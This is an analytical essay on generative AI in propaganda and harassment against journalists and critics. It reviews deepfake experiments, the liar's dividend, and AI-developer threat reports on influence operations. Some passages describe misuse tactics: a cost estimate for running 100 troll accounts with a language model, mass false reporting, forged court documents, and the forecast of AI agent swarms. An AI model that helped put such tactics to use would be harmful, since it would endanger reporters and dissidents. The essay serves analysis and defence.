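*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with influencers, consultants and advertisers who make political content in India, and with fact-checkers, journalists and officials in India and Taiwan. The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade people, not deceive them, and often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks. A government that controls the prosecutors has less reason to worry about the legal risk.

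Levy Armstrong could answer the manipulated image because her husband had filmed the arrest. As Brook and Raza report in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* (2026), she does not appear to cry at any point in the video, which lasts more than seven minutes. It also shows an agent filming her on his phone while assuring her that the footage would not end up on Twitter. "We don't want to create a false narrative," he says. She was released the day after her arrest and published the video that same day. Someone arrested with no witness and no press contacts would have had only their own word to offer.

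The fake may also have given her a legal argument. The defence lawyer Jeffrey Lichtman told The Intercept that he would try to use it as evidence of a political prosecution. Another lawyer, Ron Kuby, doubted that any judge would impose a meaningful penalty for it and thought the federal charges were the real outrage. Later events support his emphasis on the charges. Federal prosecutors also charged two journalists, Don Lemon and Georgia Fort, over the same protest. Tensley and Paul (2026) report in *A Federal Judge Is Examining the Justice Department’s Case Against Don Lemon* that in August a judge ordered the Justice Department to hand over its grand jury materials, after Lemon's lawyers alleged irregularities. Months under indictment do far more harm than a humiliating picture, and prosecutors don't need AI to bring charges.

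### How much a fake damages a reputation

Experiments can separate the effect of a fake from everything else that happens to its target. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports one run in the United States and the Netherlands. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes the design. More than 3,000 adults answered three surveys within a week in 2021. The researchers randomly assigned them to see either a genuine political speech or a deepfake. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who broke into the Capitol, and the Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigrants.

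Viewers found the fakes much less believable than the real speeches, yet they still thought worse of the politicians afterwards. The drop was largest among people who had liked the politician, since opponents already had a low opinion of them. Most of the drop had disappeared by the end of the week. A fact-check that some participants read straight after the video made them even less likely to believe the footage, but it did not repair the politician's reputation. A general warning about false news, shown beforehand, had almost no effect.

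So proving that a recording is fake may not undo the damage, at least at first. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the truth as a defence, whether a minister or a reporter. It is more encouraging that the damage faded, but that was in an experiment where nobody kept bringing the subject up. Among the Americans, a second viewing made the damage worse. In Serbia, politicians and tabloids kept using the clip of Gruhonjić, and press freedom groups say former prime minister Miloš Vučević was among those who used it to discredit Gruhonjić's work.

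The videos were crude by current standards, with visible glitches and actors' voices. Better fakes would surely convince more people, but it is hard to say how much more harm they would do, because the reputational damage in this experiment did not depend on whether viewers were convinced.

Other experiments suggest that AI gives a lie no great advantage over older methods. *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* (Hameleers, 2024) tested deepfakes and "cheapfakes", which people make with ordinary editing, and participants found neither more credible than the same falsehood in text. *Beyond textual disinformation* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026) showed 982 Americans false claims as text, as AI-generated images or as real video taken out of context. Only the real video was more credible than text, and only on the war in Ukraine, not on the disappearance of flight MH370. The clip of Gruhonjić was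 also real footage taken out of context, about a subject that already divided its audience.

The targets in the Pelosi and Buma experiment were all well-known politicians, so viewers had years of other impressions to draw on as their memory of the video faded. A fake of a local reporter will be the first thing many of its viewers learn about her. The damage might well last longer in that situation, but no experiment described here tests it.

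### Does limited demand protect a lone reporter?

Some researchers think the alarm about AI fakes is exaggerated. *Disinformation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (von Sikorski and Hameleers, 2025) reviews the debate. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that false stories were already abundant before generative AI and that their influence is limited by how many people want them and how far they spread, so making more of them changes little. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes and found no intention to deceive in half of them. They argue that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

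The cases in this section support much of this. An ordinary edit was apparently enough for Gruhonjić's enemies, and stolen photographs and actors were enough for Storm-1516. Gruhonjić's story on N1 shows how little happens when nobody with an audience takes an interest.

But the argument about demand applies mainly to elections. A fake changes few votes if it reaches only people who already despise the candidate. Reporters, however, have to fear the people who already despise them. Reporters Without Borders describes deepfakes made for harassment as ammunition for groups already hostile to the journalist. Whoever painted the wall in Novi Sad was probably hostile already, and a few such people are enough to make a family afraid to leave home.

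A reporter can also be hurt by doubts too small to matter in an election. The result will usually be the same if one voter in fifty becomes unsure about a candidate, but there may be no story if the one person who holds the documents becomes unsure about the reporter. In the Belarus investigation, Schmidt's source needed only to wonder whether Schmidt had published the smear to put the story at risk.

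If distribution decides how much harm a fake does, the advantage goes to whoever controls large audiences, which in Serbia means the government and the media close to it. A Serbian activist with a perfect deepfake of a minister would struggle to get it on the evening news and could expect a visit from the police. In Gruhonjić's case, the police could not find people he says he could identify from his own camera footage.

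On this evidence, a fabrication hurts a critic more than an incumbent when officials or their allies spread it, but most of that advantage predates generative AI. AI removes the need for a real recording of the damaging words or behavior. An editor can only cut what someone has really said, and Gruhonjić's joke happened to contain a usable sentence. Tódová had said nothing of the kind, and no camera had recorded Levy Armstrong crying. Careful people used to be fairly safe from damaging edits, but ministers and reporters alike are losing that protection.

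## Can harassment of critics now be automated?

Harassment looks easier to automate than deception, because an abusive message can work as soon as its target reads it, while a deepfake has to find an audience. How much of it software could take over depends on the work a campaign involves, so this section starts with one that people ran themselves.

### The campaign against José Rubén Zamora

José Rubén Zamora founded *elPeriódico*, a Guatemalan newspaper known for investigating corruption. Police detained him at his home in July 2022. GIJN's *In a Hostile Climate, Guatemala’s Journalists Fear the Law* reports that press freedom groups called for his release and Rafael Curruchiche, the head of a special prosecutor's office, addressed the public about the arrest. Zamora then spent more than two years in jail.

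The researcher Harald Waxenecker studied how people on X treated Zamora and his family. The Reuters Institute's *Anatomy of a hate campaign* reports that he found a small number of voices leading a structured smear campaign that framed journalism as a crime. In eP Investiga's *José Rubén Zamora*, an October 2026 interview, Zamora said that Waxenecker had analysed more than 675,000 interactions and found patterns of harassment and amplification that suggest coordination. Zamora named three of the central accounts. Two belong to Ricardo Méndez Ruiz and Raúl Falla of the Foundation Against Terrorism, a private group that has brought criminal complaints against journalists, judges and anti-corruption prosecutors. The third, ¡Yes, Master!, is anonymous.

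Zamora is hardly neutral about a study of his own persecution, but he does not overstate it. He says the public exchanges between these accounts justify an investigation but do not prove a crime. Network patterns are also weak evidence of a plan, because people who share an enemy will repost one another even without one.

Two of the three accounts belong to public figures who post under their own names, so a shortage of writers can't have been much of an obstacle. Some accounts also seem to have had help from inside the justice system, which a language model could not have supplied. Zamora cites the European Union's election observers, who documented that some accounts published confidential judicial information early.

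Events in 2026 show how little text a threat needs. In May, the account ¡Yes, Master! posted that Zamora and two other journalists had won a trip to "La Playita", the little beach. Juan Francisco Solórzano Foppa, Zamora's former lawyer, was murdered on 17 October. Three days later the account used the same expression about Zamora's son Ramón, who publicly called it a death threat. Zamora does not claim that the people who threatened his family killed Foppa. Prensa Libre's *Jose Rubén Zamora amplía denuncia por amenazas contra su familia* (2026) reports that he widened his complaint to prosecutors later that month. Anyone could have written the line about the beach for free, and it became frightening because of the murder.

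Guatemala also has "net centers", troll farms that attack journalists from anonymous accounts. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) reviewed dozens of posts attacking the reporter Nelton Rivera, several of which showed him behind bars next to Zamora. Making such posts is the kind of work that generative AI could most easily take over, but these pictures were menacing because Zamora really was in jail.

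### Which parts can a language model do?

A harassment campaign involves several kinds of work, and language models do not help equally with all of them.

| Work | What becomes cheaper | What remains scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling the target | Reading years of posts and articles | Private facts that could do damage |
| Writing | Abuse in any language and many styles | Very little |
| Running personas | Keeping many invented people consistent | Accounts that platforms and readers accept as real |
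| Amplifying | Timing and varying replies | Followers, and public figures willing to repeat the message |
| Filing complaints | Plausible reports to platforms, employers and prosecutors | Someone who will act on them |

Hacking may give harassers the private facts they lack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group that automated much of its work with AI agents. The group, which Anthropic links to the Russian state, took over WhatsApp accounts and copied conversations in bulk. Its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. Anthropic concludes that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored hackers and individuals. The group's victims were mostly governments and companies, but a harassment campaign that drew on a reporter's private messages would be much more dangerous than one based on her public posts.

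Models can already run fake personas to some extent. *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a commercial service that used Claude to decide when about 100 fake political personas should comment on, like or share real people's posts. The personas engaged with tens of thousands of genuine accounts, but none of their content went viral. Anthropic thought the operation resembled state-affiliated campaigns but did not confirm that a state was involved. A network described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) invented American and Chinese immigrant characters to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. Its operators also asked ChatGPT for code to help them manage accounts on several platforms.

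Reach is harder to automate. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, who generated seven tweets with a single prompt. Investigators found six of them posted by different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concludes that follower count probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text. Six tweets are a tiny sample and their wording differed, but wording is unlikely to explain a more than 2,600-fold difference in views.

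Platforms can limit the supply of fake accounts by removing them, but they do so unevenly. Meta took down the Facebook pages of one Russian-origin operation described in the same OpenAI report. X has a weaker record. *A Platform Problem* (Cohen, 2025) describes a University of Southern California study of English-language posts from January 2022 to June 2023, which found that X struggled to curb both hate speech and inauthentic accounts. Most of that period came before cheap language models were widely available, so the problem did not depend on AI.

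Automation may help attackers most with filing complaints, because a platform or a prosecutor's office has to process whatever it receives, while a reader can ignore a lie. If a platform suspends accounts partly based on how many users report them, a thousand machine-written reports could get a dissident's account suspended even if nobody believed them. Sending more complaints doesn't help with a prosecutor, who needs only one if he wants to act and will disregard any number if he doesn't.

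### How much does cheap writing save?

A case that OpenAI calls "Trolling Stone" provides a realistic posting volume for a cost comparison. Its operators defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian arrested in Argentina and accused of leading a cult, and posted comments attacking *Rolling Stone*'s Argentinian edition for its reporting on him. Their instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day. The comparison uses the following assumptions for an organiser who wants 100 such accounts.

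- The accounts post for 30 days, which requires 60,000 short posts.
- A paid writer produces 30 posts an hour and earns $5 an hour.
- A language model reads 500 tokens of instructions and context for each post and writes 60. Tokens are the word fragments by which developers charge.
- The model costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, roughly what developers listed for strong models in 2025. Smaller models cost less and can also write insults, so this should overstate the present cost.

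The writers need 2,000 hours and cost $10,000. The model costs $96, about a hundredth as much, with $60 for reading 30 million tokens and $36 for writing 3.6 million.

Supervision reduces the saving. Someone paid at the same rate to check each post for ten seconds would take 167 hours and cost $833, nearly nine times as much as the model. Operators do edit their output. In two of OpenAI's cases, published articles matched ChatGPT's text except that the long dashes were gone, apparently removed to hide the use of AI, and one of them came out garbled.

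Writing is also only part of what a campaign costs. The user linked to Rybar asked ChatGPT to work on proposals for operations in Africa, which included recruiting local agents and organising large events. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. At the rates above, a year of human writing would cost $120,000, a fifth of that. An organiser who replaced the writers with an unsupervised model could run an operation about 25% larger for the same money. More generally, if writing takes a share *s* of the budget and becomes free, the campaign can grow by a factor of at most

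1 / (1 − *s*).

That rises from 1.25 when *s* is 0.2 to 10 when *s* is 0.9. The saving therefore matters most to those who already have everything but writers, such as a ruling party with friendly tabloids and popular accounts. It also matters to a private stalker, who sends messages straight to the victim and needs no audience. A government whose staff already write such posts, as in Zhanggong, saves little.

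Harm need not grow in proportion to the number of posts either, and a reporter can mute the accounts that insult her. But the more abuse she receives, the more someone has to read to find the real threats. Machine-written abuse that varies in wording and mentions her street or her children would make that search slower and more upsetting. No study described here measures how fear or silence changes with the number of messages, so the cost comparison can't be used to estimate harm.

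### What have governments tried?

The most detailed account of a state using a chatbot against its critics comes from regular status reports that a user asked ChatGPT to edit. The reports covered what the user called "cyber special operations", meaning covert campaigns against opponents in China and abroad. OpenAI linked the account to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement and banned it.

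The reports described far more than posting. Taiwan News reports that the user mentioned over 100 tactics at different times. In one case, operators posed as US immigration officials and warned a US-based dissident that their statements had broken the law. In another, they forged US county court documents to get social media content removed, though they never fully carried out the plan. The tactics also included using thousands of fake accounts to report dissidents' accounts to platforms, according to MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026).

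The user also asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. CyberScoop reports that the user returned weeks later with prompts indicating that the operation had gone ahead. OpenAI then found accounts posting similar hashtags and memes, but ChatGPT had not written the posts. The refusal may have delayed the operators, but it did not stop them, because they had other ways to produce the material.

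The evidence for state involvement is unusually specific, but it comes from one company's reading of its own logs. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports only that OpenAI "interpreted" the evidence as a sign of a large effort by law enforcement. Officials also have reasons to exaggerate when they write to their superiors. The posts about Takaichi are some outside confirmation that at least one of the operations was real.

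Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, called the operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained", as quoted in Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). His description suggests that AI has not yet replaced the people who carry them out. In this case, ChatGPT mostly polished the reports of a bureaucracy that could harass dissidents without it.

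An earlier case involved AI-written abuse more directly. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes accounts of likely Chinese origin that generated social media comments, some attacking the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch. The users also had ChatGPT write internal documents, including a performance review of the operation. The signs of state ties were weaker than in the later case because a contractor might also write such documents.

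In *The Era of A.I. Propaganda Has Arrived*, Vanderbilt University researchers Goldstein and Benson (2025) describe leaked files from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with roots in the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. They report that GoLaxy had built a system to profile people and address them through realistic fake personas, and had collected profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. The files also suggested that the company had worked in Hong Kong, identifying critics of the 2020 national security law on Twitter and replying to them through fake accounts. GoLaxy denied running bot networks or doing such work in Hong Kong. The files are better evidence of what the company wanted to sell than of what it achieved, and they contain no independent measure of how many people its personas reached or silenced.

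Where investigators could measure reach, it was usually small. Trolling Stone's Facebook pages generally had a few hundred followers, and a typical post drew fewer than ten reactions. A Russian-origin campaign that OpenAI nicknamed "No Bell" had one page with some 3,000 followers and three with almost none. It promoted articles by a "Dr Manuel Godsin", who does not appear to exist. One article accused Crisis Action, a British non-governmental organisation, of stirring up protests in South Africa. OpenAI found no direct evidence that the Russian government ran this campaign, so it is better described as "aligned" than "state-linked".

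Both operations did much better when they reached readers through existing news outlets. A small newsroom that will print a free article is easier to exploit than a platform's ranking system. News sites in several African countries published Godsin's articles, and regional outlets in Argentina published some of Trolling Stone's. OpenAI rated both operations at the low end of the fourth level on a six-point scale of how far an influence operation has spread, entirely because these outlets published their articles.

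These results could understate the danger, because a developer can report only what it catches. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI noted that much suspicious activity is ambiguous, since a request to translate a text looks the same whether the purpose is innocent or not. Developers also cannot see what people do with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Competent operators are therefore probably underrepresented. However, Anthropic says it publishes its most notable cases rather than typical ones, so the average abuser is presumably less capable than those in its reports.

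### The forecast of AI swarms

Some researchers expect AI to overcome the remaining bottlenecks. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, a policy article in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn of large groups of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal. Such agents would vary what they write, watch how people respond and adjust with little human supervision. The researchers worry most about manufactured consensus, in which a few operators make an opinion look widely held. The same methods could make an organised attack on a journalist look like spontaneous public anger.

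This is a forecast about what existing parts could do in combination. Credible accounts are scarce today partly because someone has to spend months making each one seem like a person, with hobbies, friends and a history of harmless remarks. The forecast's most important claim for harassment is that an agent could keep this up for thousands of accounts at once. If it works, the shortage that limited Trolling Stone and No Bell would ease, and attackers could grow their own reach instead of having to buy or borrow it.

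Harassment of critics may not be easy to automate. People's attention does not grow with the number of accounts, so a swarm of AI agents would have to compete for it with real people and other swarms. Agents pursuing the same goal may leave statistical traces of coordination even when no two posts look alike. Platforms can also demand stronger proof that an account belongs to a person, though that would hurt dissidents who need anonymity. The operations that developers have exposed look little like the forecast swarms. In Trolling Stone, a user in Pakistan was still asking ChatGPT how to carry out instructions that someone else had sent.

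As with deepfakes, the objection about attention is weaker when the aim is harassment. To drive a reporter off a platform, a swarm has to reach only her, and perhaps her editor and family, so outsiders may never notice.

### Silence without persuasion

The best recent figures on self-censorship come from the UN Women survey of women in public life. Posetti and colleagues report in its second part, published in April 2026, that 45% of the women journalists and media workers surveyed censored themselves on social media in response to online violence, and 22% did so at work.

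| Group | On social media | At work |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists and media workers | 45% | 22% |
| Human rights defenders and activists | 43% | 20% |
| Writers and other public communicators | 50% | 26% |

A reporter who stops posting her opinions may still publish her investigations, so readers lose less than the higher of the two figures suggests. The public loses more when reporters hold back at work, as the 22% do, because some of what they leave out will be reporting.

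In the comparable 2020 survey, 30% of women journalists said they censored themselves on social media. The increase of 15 percentage points is too large to be due to chance in sampling, but the survey can't show how much of it AI caused, because the question was about online violence in general. The two surveys also reached different volunteers, and politics and platform moderation changed in many countries between them.

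About 19% of the women journalists surveyed reported AI-assisted abuse, and 45% said they censored themselves. Even if all those who reported AI-assisted abuse censored themselves, they would make up less than half of the self-censoring group. Most of the self-censorship would then have some other cause, unless many victims failed to recognise AI-written abuse. AI could still be the main cause of the 15-point increase in self-censorship, since the share who reported AI-assisted abuse is larger than the increase. Deepfakes alone can't explain the increase, because fewer than 5% of the journalists had been victims of them.

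The testimonies show how abuse can silence people who know that it is false. An Indian environmental journalist told the researchers that thousands of WhatsApp messages had called her a traitor, and that local activists stirred up by the posts had confronted her relatives. She and her colleagues began to withdraw from investigative reporting, though nobody had changed her mind about her work. The messages only had to convince a few people who lived near her family. Another respondent, a journalist and community organiser, resigned in December 2023 because she could no longer cope with the pressure, and was living on rice porridge when she answered the survey.

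Official responses can also push women out of public debate. Of the women who had reported online violence to the police, only 10% said that it led to charges. About a quarter said the police had made them feel responsible for protecting themselves, for example by leaving social media, avoiding controversial subjects or moving to a less visible job. Such advice may be well meant, but women who follow it do what their harassers wanted.

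The small audiences in the threat reports are therefore only partly reassuring. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* argues that likes and retweets are the wrong measure of China's influence operations, because the operations combine online manipulation with offline coercion. Engagement figures don't show who saw a post. A post with 57 views has failed as propaganda, but it may have succeeded as a threat if the dissident it named was one of the viewers.

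Critics can automate abuse too, and some use it against officials, who also suffer from it. But a threat is more effective when its target has reason to believe it. Chinese dissidents abroad know that the police can visit their parents, and Guatemalan reporters know that the newspaper publisher José Rubén Zamora was jailed. A freelance reporter who receives ten thousand machine-written threats also has to read them herself, whereas a minister usually has staff to do it.

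## Does calling real evidence fake protect those in power?

An official filmed taking a bribe can try to discredit the recording by calling it a deepfake, without needing a forger or a troll farm. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit of such false denials. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), they argue that this dividend grows as public warnings about deepfakes succeed, because the warnings make people readier to doubt any recording.

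Chesney and Citron also describe a riskier method, in which the accused fabricates a recording that contradicts the accusation. They expect this to work best where no reporters are involved and nobody else has the skill to expose the fraud. Those conditions are more likely when a villager complains about a provincial police force than when someone accuses a president.

They argue that doubt favours the authorities because, when people stop trusting what they see and hear, truth becomes a matter of opinion and influence passes to those whose opinions are most prominent. They give less support for this claim than for the rest of their argument. People who no longer trust recordings might turn to the government, but they might also turn to their friends, their party or a preacher. The harm to newsrooms is more definite. Editors who fear that a disturbing video is fake, or that someone planted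 it to trap them, may hold it back while they check, even if nobody has called it fake.

### How much doubt should fakes create?

Suppose that *r* genuine recordings and *f* fakes of the same kind are in circulation, and that viewers cannot tell them apart. The chance that any one of them is genuine is

r / (r + f).

Suppose a viewer cannot tell genuine recordings from fakes. The probability they should assign to any recording being genuine is then the proportion that are genuine. With nine genuine recordings and one fake, that is 90%. With nine of each, it is 50%, although the genuine recordings have not changed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the liar's dividend as one minus this probability for a genuine recording, so in this example it rises from 10% to 50%.

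A check that viewers trust, and that is right 90% of the time about genuine and fake recordings alike, would restore the confidence that the extra fakes took away. On average it passes 8.1 of the nine genuine recordings and 0.9 of the nine fakes, so a recording that passes has a 90% chance of being genuine. But if the number of fakes grew to 81, that chance would fall back to 50%.

The check also harms some honest people. It wrongly fails one genuine recording in ten, and viewers who trust it will give that recording a 10% chance of being genuine, instead of the 50% they would have given it without a check. Digital signatures that record a file's origin have a similar drawback, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, because once most genuine recordings carry a signature, a genuine recording without one becomes easier to deny.

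*f* includes only fakes that a viewer could confuse with the recording in question, so the total amount of AI-generated video online is a poor guide to it. But *f* can jump after a big event. When the United States struck Venezuela in January 2026, AI-made videos of huge celebrations that never happened spread online. The public broadcaster BTPM (2026) reported that Hany Farid, who studies such material at the University of California, Berkeley, said he had never seen anything like it in scale, speed and sophistication.

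The calculation so far leaves out the denial. A denial should sway a careful viewer only if innocent people deny more often than guilty ones. Suppose everyone shown in a fake denies it, and so do half of the people shown in genuine recordings. In the case with nine fakes and nine genuine recordings, the denials come from nine innocent people and, on average, 4.5 guilty ones, so the chance that a denied recording is genuine falls from 50% to 33%. If every guilty person learns to deny, the chance returns to 50%. By this reasoning, the first politicians to blame AI gain the most, and the excuse becomes less effective as others copy it.

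Doubt also protects innocent people. A viewer who believes only half of all recordings may reject a fake of a reporter taking money, which a viewer who believes nine in ten would probably accept. Critics in Sudan could have benefited from such doubt. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) describes an AI-generated recording in which leaders of a civilian political coalition seemed to conspire with a paramilitary commander before the country's civil war. National television shared it as part of the propaganda around the war. The protection is only partial because, as Petrova reported, a deepfake can damage a reputation even among viewers who suspect it is fake.

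The net effect depends on which side relies more on recordings. Suppose that in one year critics publish 20 genuine recordings of officials, and the officials' allies spread five fakes of critics. If belief in each recording falls from 90% to 50%, the critics lose the equivalent of eight fully believed recordings and are spared the equivalent of two fully believed fakes. If they had published five recordings and faced 20 fakes, they would have gained overall. Critics probably rely on recordings more, because officials can also make their case through courts, documents and press conferences. But governments also need people to believe some recordings, such as footage of an air strike or of a leader rumoured to be dead.

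### Five experiments with American adults

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar’s Dividend*, tested whether politicians can keep support after a scandal by falsely calling it misinformation. They ran five survey experiments on 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Most read about it, but in two of the experiments some watched a clip instead. Participants then saw either no response from the politician or one written by the researchers, and said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

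The researchers wrote two kinds of false claim for the politician. In one, the politician appealed to general confusion, saying "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". In the other, the politician said opponents would say anything to do harm, and called on supporters to stand firm. When the scandal was on video, the politician claimed the clip was a deepfake.

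| Scandal shown as | Politician's claim | Compared with | Change in support (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | General confusion | Silence | +0.17 |
| Text | Opponents to blame | Silence | +0.21 |
| Video | General confusion | Silence | No significant change in either experiment |
| Video | Opponents to blame | Silence | No significant change in 2021, +0.14 in 2022 |
| Text | General confusion | Apology | +0.10 |
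| Text | General confusion | Plain denial | +0.06, not significant |

In the first experiment, 44% of participants who read about a scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34% of those who saw either false claim. The claims also worked on the other party's voters. Blaming opponents raised support by 0.17 standard deviations among them and by 0.28 among people who shared the politician's party. A standard deviation measures how widely participants' answers vary, and political psychologists regard a change of 0.2 as medium-sized.

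Only one of the four tests with video found a gain, although video is where deepfakes should have made the biggest difference. That test took place in November 2022, just after the midterm elections, when party feeling was high. Awareness of deepfakes had also grown, with the share of participants who had never heard of them falling from 22% in early 2021 to 8% in late 2022. Schiff and colleagues could not tell which of these changes mattered, and the two experiments also recruited people through different companies. The single gain could also be partly due to chance.

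The results for plain denials also fit the theory poorly. Claiming misinformation did not work significantly better than simply saying the story was untrue, which politicians did long before generative AI existed. Schiff and colleagues suggest that liars today may gain no more than liars always did, or that the general confusion may have made plain denials more effective too. Their data can't show which explanation is right. Powerful people were certainly calling evidence fake before they could point to good deepfakes. For example, Syria's president Bashar al-Assad tried to discredit an Amnesty International report by saying, "You can forge anything these days".

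In terms of the earlier calculation, American viewers in 2021 and 2022 seem to have been near the 90% end, at least for video. That made it hard for guilty politicians to dismiss real videos as fake. But *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) points out that if video is so convincing, innocent politicians may also find it hard to rebut a real deepfake. All of this may have changed since, because the experiments ran before deepfakes became widely popular, as Williamson cautions in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*.

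It is less clear why the claims worked. In the fifth experiment, which used the most direct question about belief, 44% of people who saw no response believed that the politician had made the remark, compared with 36% of those who read one claim and 35% of those who read the other. Three of the earlier experiments, which used a vaguer question, found no significant effect on belief. Some participants may have supported the politician without believing the claim, for instance because they liked seeing someone attack the press.

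Trust in the media was no lower after a politician falsely claimed that real evidence was fake than after the politician stayed silent. It was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a false claim than after an apology, perhaps because a politician who apologises confirms that the reporters were right. However, each participant read at most one denial, and only 23 to 33% of those who read none trusted the media. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how people respond to hearing such claims every week for years.

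Fact-checks looked promising in the second experiment. The claim of general confusion raised support by 0.08 standard deviations, and this gain nearly disappeared among people who also read a fact-check rejecting the claim. But the gain was only borderline significant, so the fact-check had little to remove. A correction may still work better against a liar than it did for Pelosi and Buma, the victims of the experimental deepfakes.

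### Unfamiliar videos and a different comparison

In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) suspected that the American experiments had understated the effect for video. Participants in those experiments had rated half the clips as somewhat familiar, and people tend to find familiar information more believable. The researchers therefore showed Germans genuine clips of two American state legislators slurring their speech, and asked them to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

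On a seven-point scale, participants rated the politicians' leadership at about 4.2 after the deepfake claim and 3.0 after the apology. The gap is roughly one standard deviation, about ten times the advantage over apologizing that Schiff and colleagues found when scandals were reported in text.

Much of the gap may come from the apology. A politician who apologises for being drunk at work admits to a failing that bears directly on leadership, whereas one who says nothing leaves viewers to make up their own minds. Every group in Grohmann and colleagues' study saw a response, so the result cannot show how much the lie raised the ratings and how much the apology lowered them. The apology explanation also fits their finding that only about a sixth of the gap was statistically linked to viewers' thinking that the video was manipulated.

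Participants rated whether the video had been manipulated on a scale from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), with 4 meaning undecided. The average was about 4.7 after the deepfake claim and 3.7 after the apology. Many viewers were therefore unsure about a genuine video even after reading what looked like a confession. Participants had just read a definition of deepfakes, which may have prompted them to suspect manipulation.

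The final sample was 182 people with an average age of about 30, and 63% of them were students. None of them could vote for either politician or had any reason to defend one. The researchers collected their data in early 2024, so both sets of results come from people who had not yet seen the video generators of 2025 and 2026. The German study does suggest that the excuse works better when the footage is new and the politician is obscure, which would make it most useful to someone like a mayor or a police chief.

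Neither team compared incumbents with challengers. For ethical reasons, Schiff and colleagues used politicians who had left office, and both legislators in the German study were in office. It is therefore unknown whether voters give a sitting president more or less credit than an opposition candidate for the same denial, or whether they punish one of them more when the lie comes out. An experiment could test that fairly easily. The advantage that probably matters most is reach, which is harder to test because researchers make sure that every participant reads the denial. Outside the laboratory, a president's denial leads the evening news, while a village activist's may reach nobody. Judges and prosecutors who answer to the president may also find it convenient to accept his version, whatever the public thinks.

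### Two false claims in Sudan

Evidence from outside democracies is scarce, but Mohamed studied how Sudanese users of X reacted to recordings from Sudan's civil war. The war began in April 2023 between the army, which controls the government, and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces.

In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol said that AI had produced a leaked recording of him and others disparaging the 2018 revolution. The recording was authentic. Of the 105 most-liked comments that Mohamed analysed, 91.4% expressed distrust of his statement and 1.9% accepted it. Some commenters thought AI could not yet imitate technical details such as the way the voices overlapped. Others said he had long been known for such views, and one told him he was too unimportant for anyone to fake.

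Ardol's lie seems to have convinced few commenters, though the figures probably exaggerate how badly it failed. "Distrust" covered any objection to the post, the most-liked comments tend to be the harshest, and people who believed Ardol may not have commented. Commenters also reacted in much the same way to a recording that really was fake. When an Israeli presenter posted an AI-generated recording of the army's leader ordering attacks on civilians, 82.1% of 106 comments expressed distrust, mostly because of who had posted it. A few people believed the recording was real and defended what the general seemed to say.

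Another false claim was much more successful. Early in the war, army supporters spread the story that the paramilitary commander, Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, was dead and that any footage of him was AI-generated. The fact-checking organisation Beam Reports later surveyed people about the rumour, and only 52.6% of the 378 respondents who had seen a video of him after his supposed death believed it was real. Ardol even used the story in his own defence, saying that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice, including the voices of the dead.

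Mohamed attributes the difference to what people wanted to be true. Many Sudanese hated Hemedti or hoped that his death would end the war, and a third of the people in the Beam Reports survey said the news had made them happy. Ardol was asking people who disliked him to give him the benefit of the doubt. If this is right, calling evidence fake helps people with devoted supporters or hated enemies, and does little for a discredited official. Popular rulers and popular opposition leaders would both gain from it. Hemedti commanded his own army, so he was not a vulnerable critic, but the same method would work against an exile whom state television had taught people to hate.

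### Officials who blamed AI

*Fake news?* (The Star, 2025) notes that two governments blamed AI for inconvenient footage on the same day, 2 September 2025. One video showed someone throwing a black bag and a long white object from an upper window of the White House. *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'* (Bennett, 2025) reports that a White House official had said it showed a contractor doing "regular maintenance". Hours later, President Trump told reporters that the video was probably AI-generated because, he said, the windows do not open. Newsday (2025) reports that Farid examined the video and found consistent shadows and no watermark of the kind that some AI tools insert.

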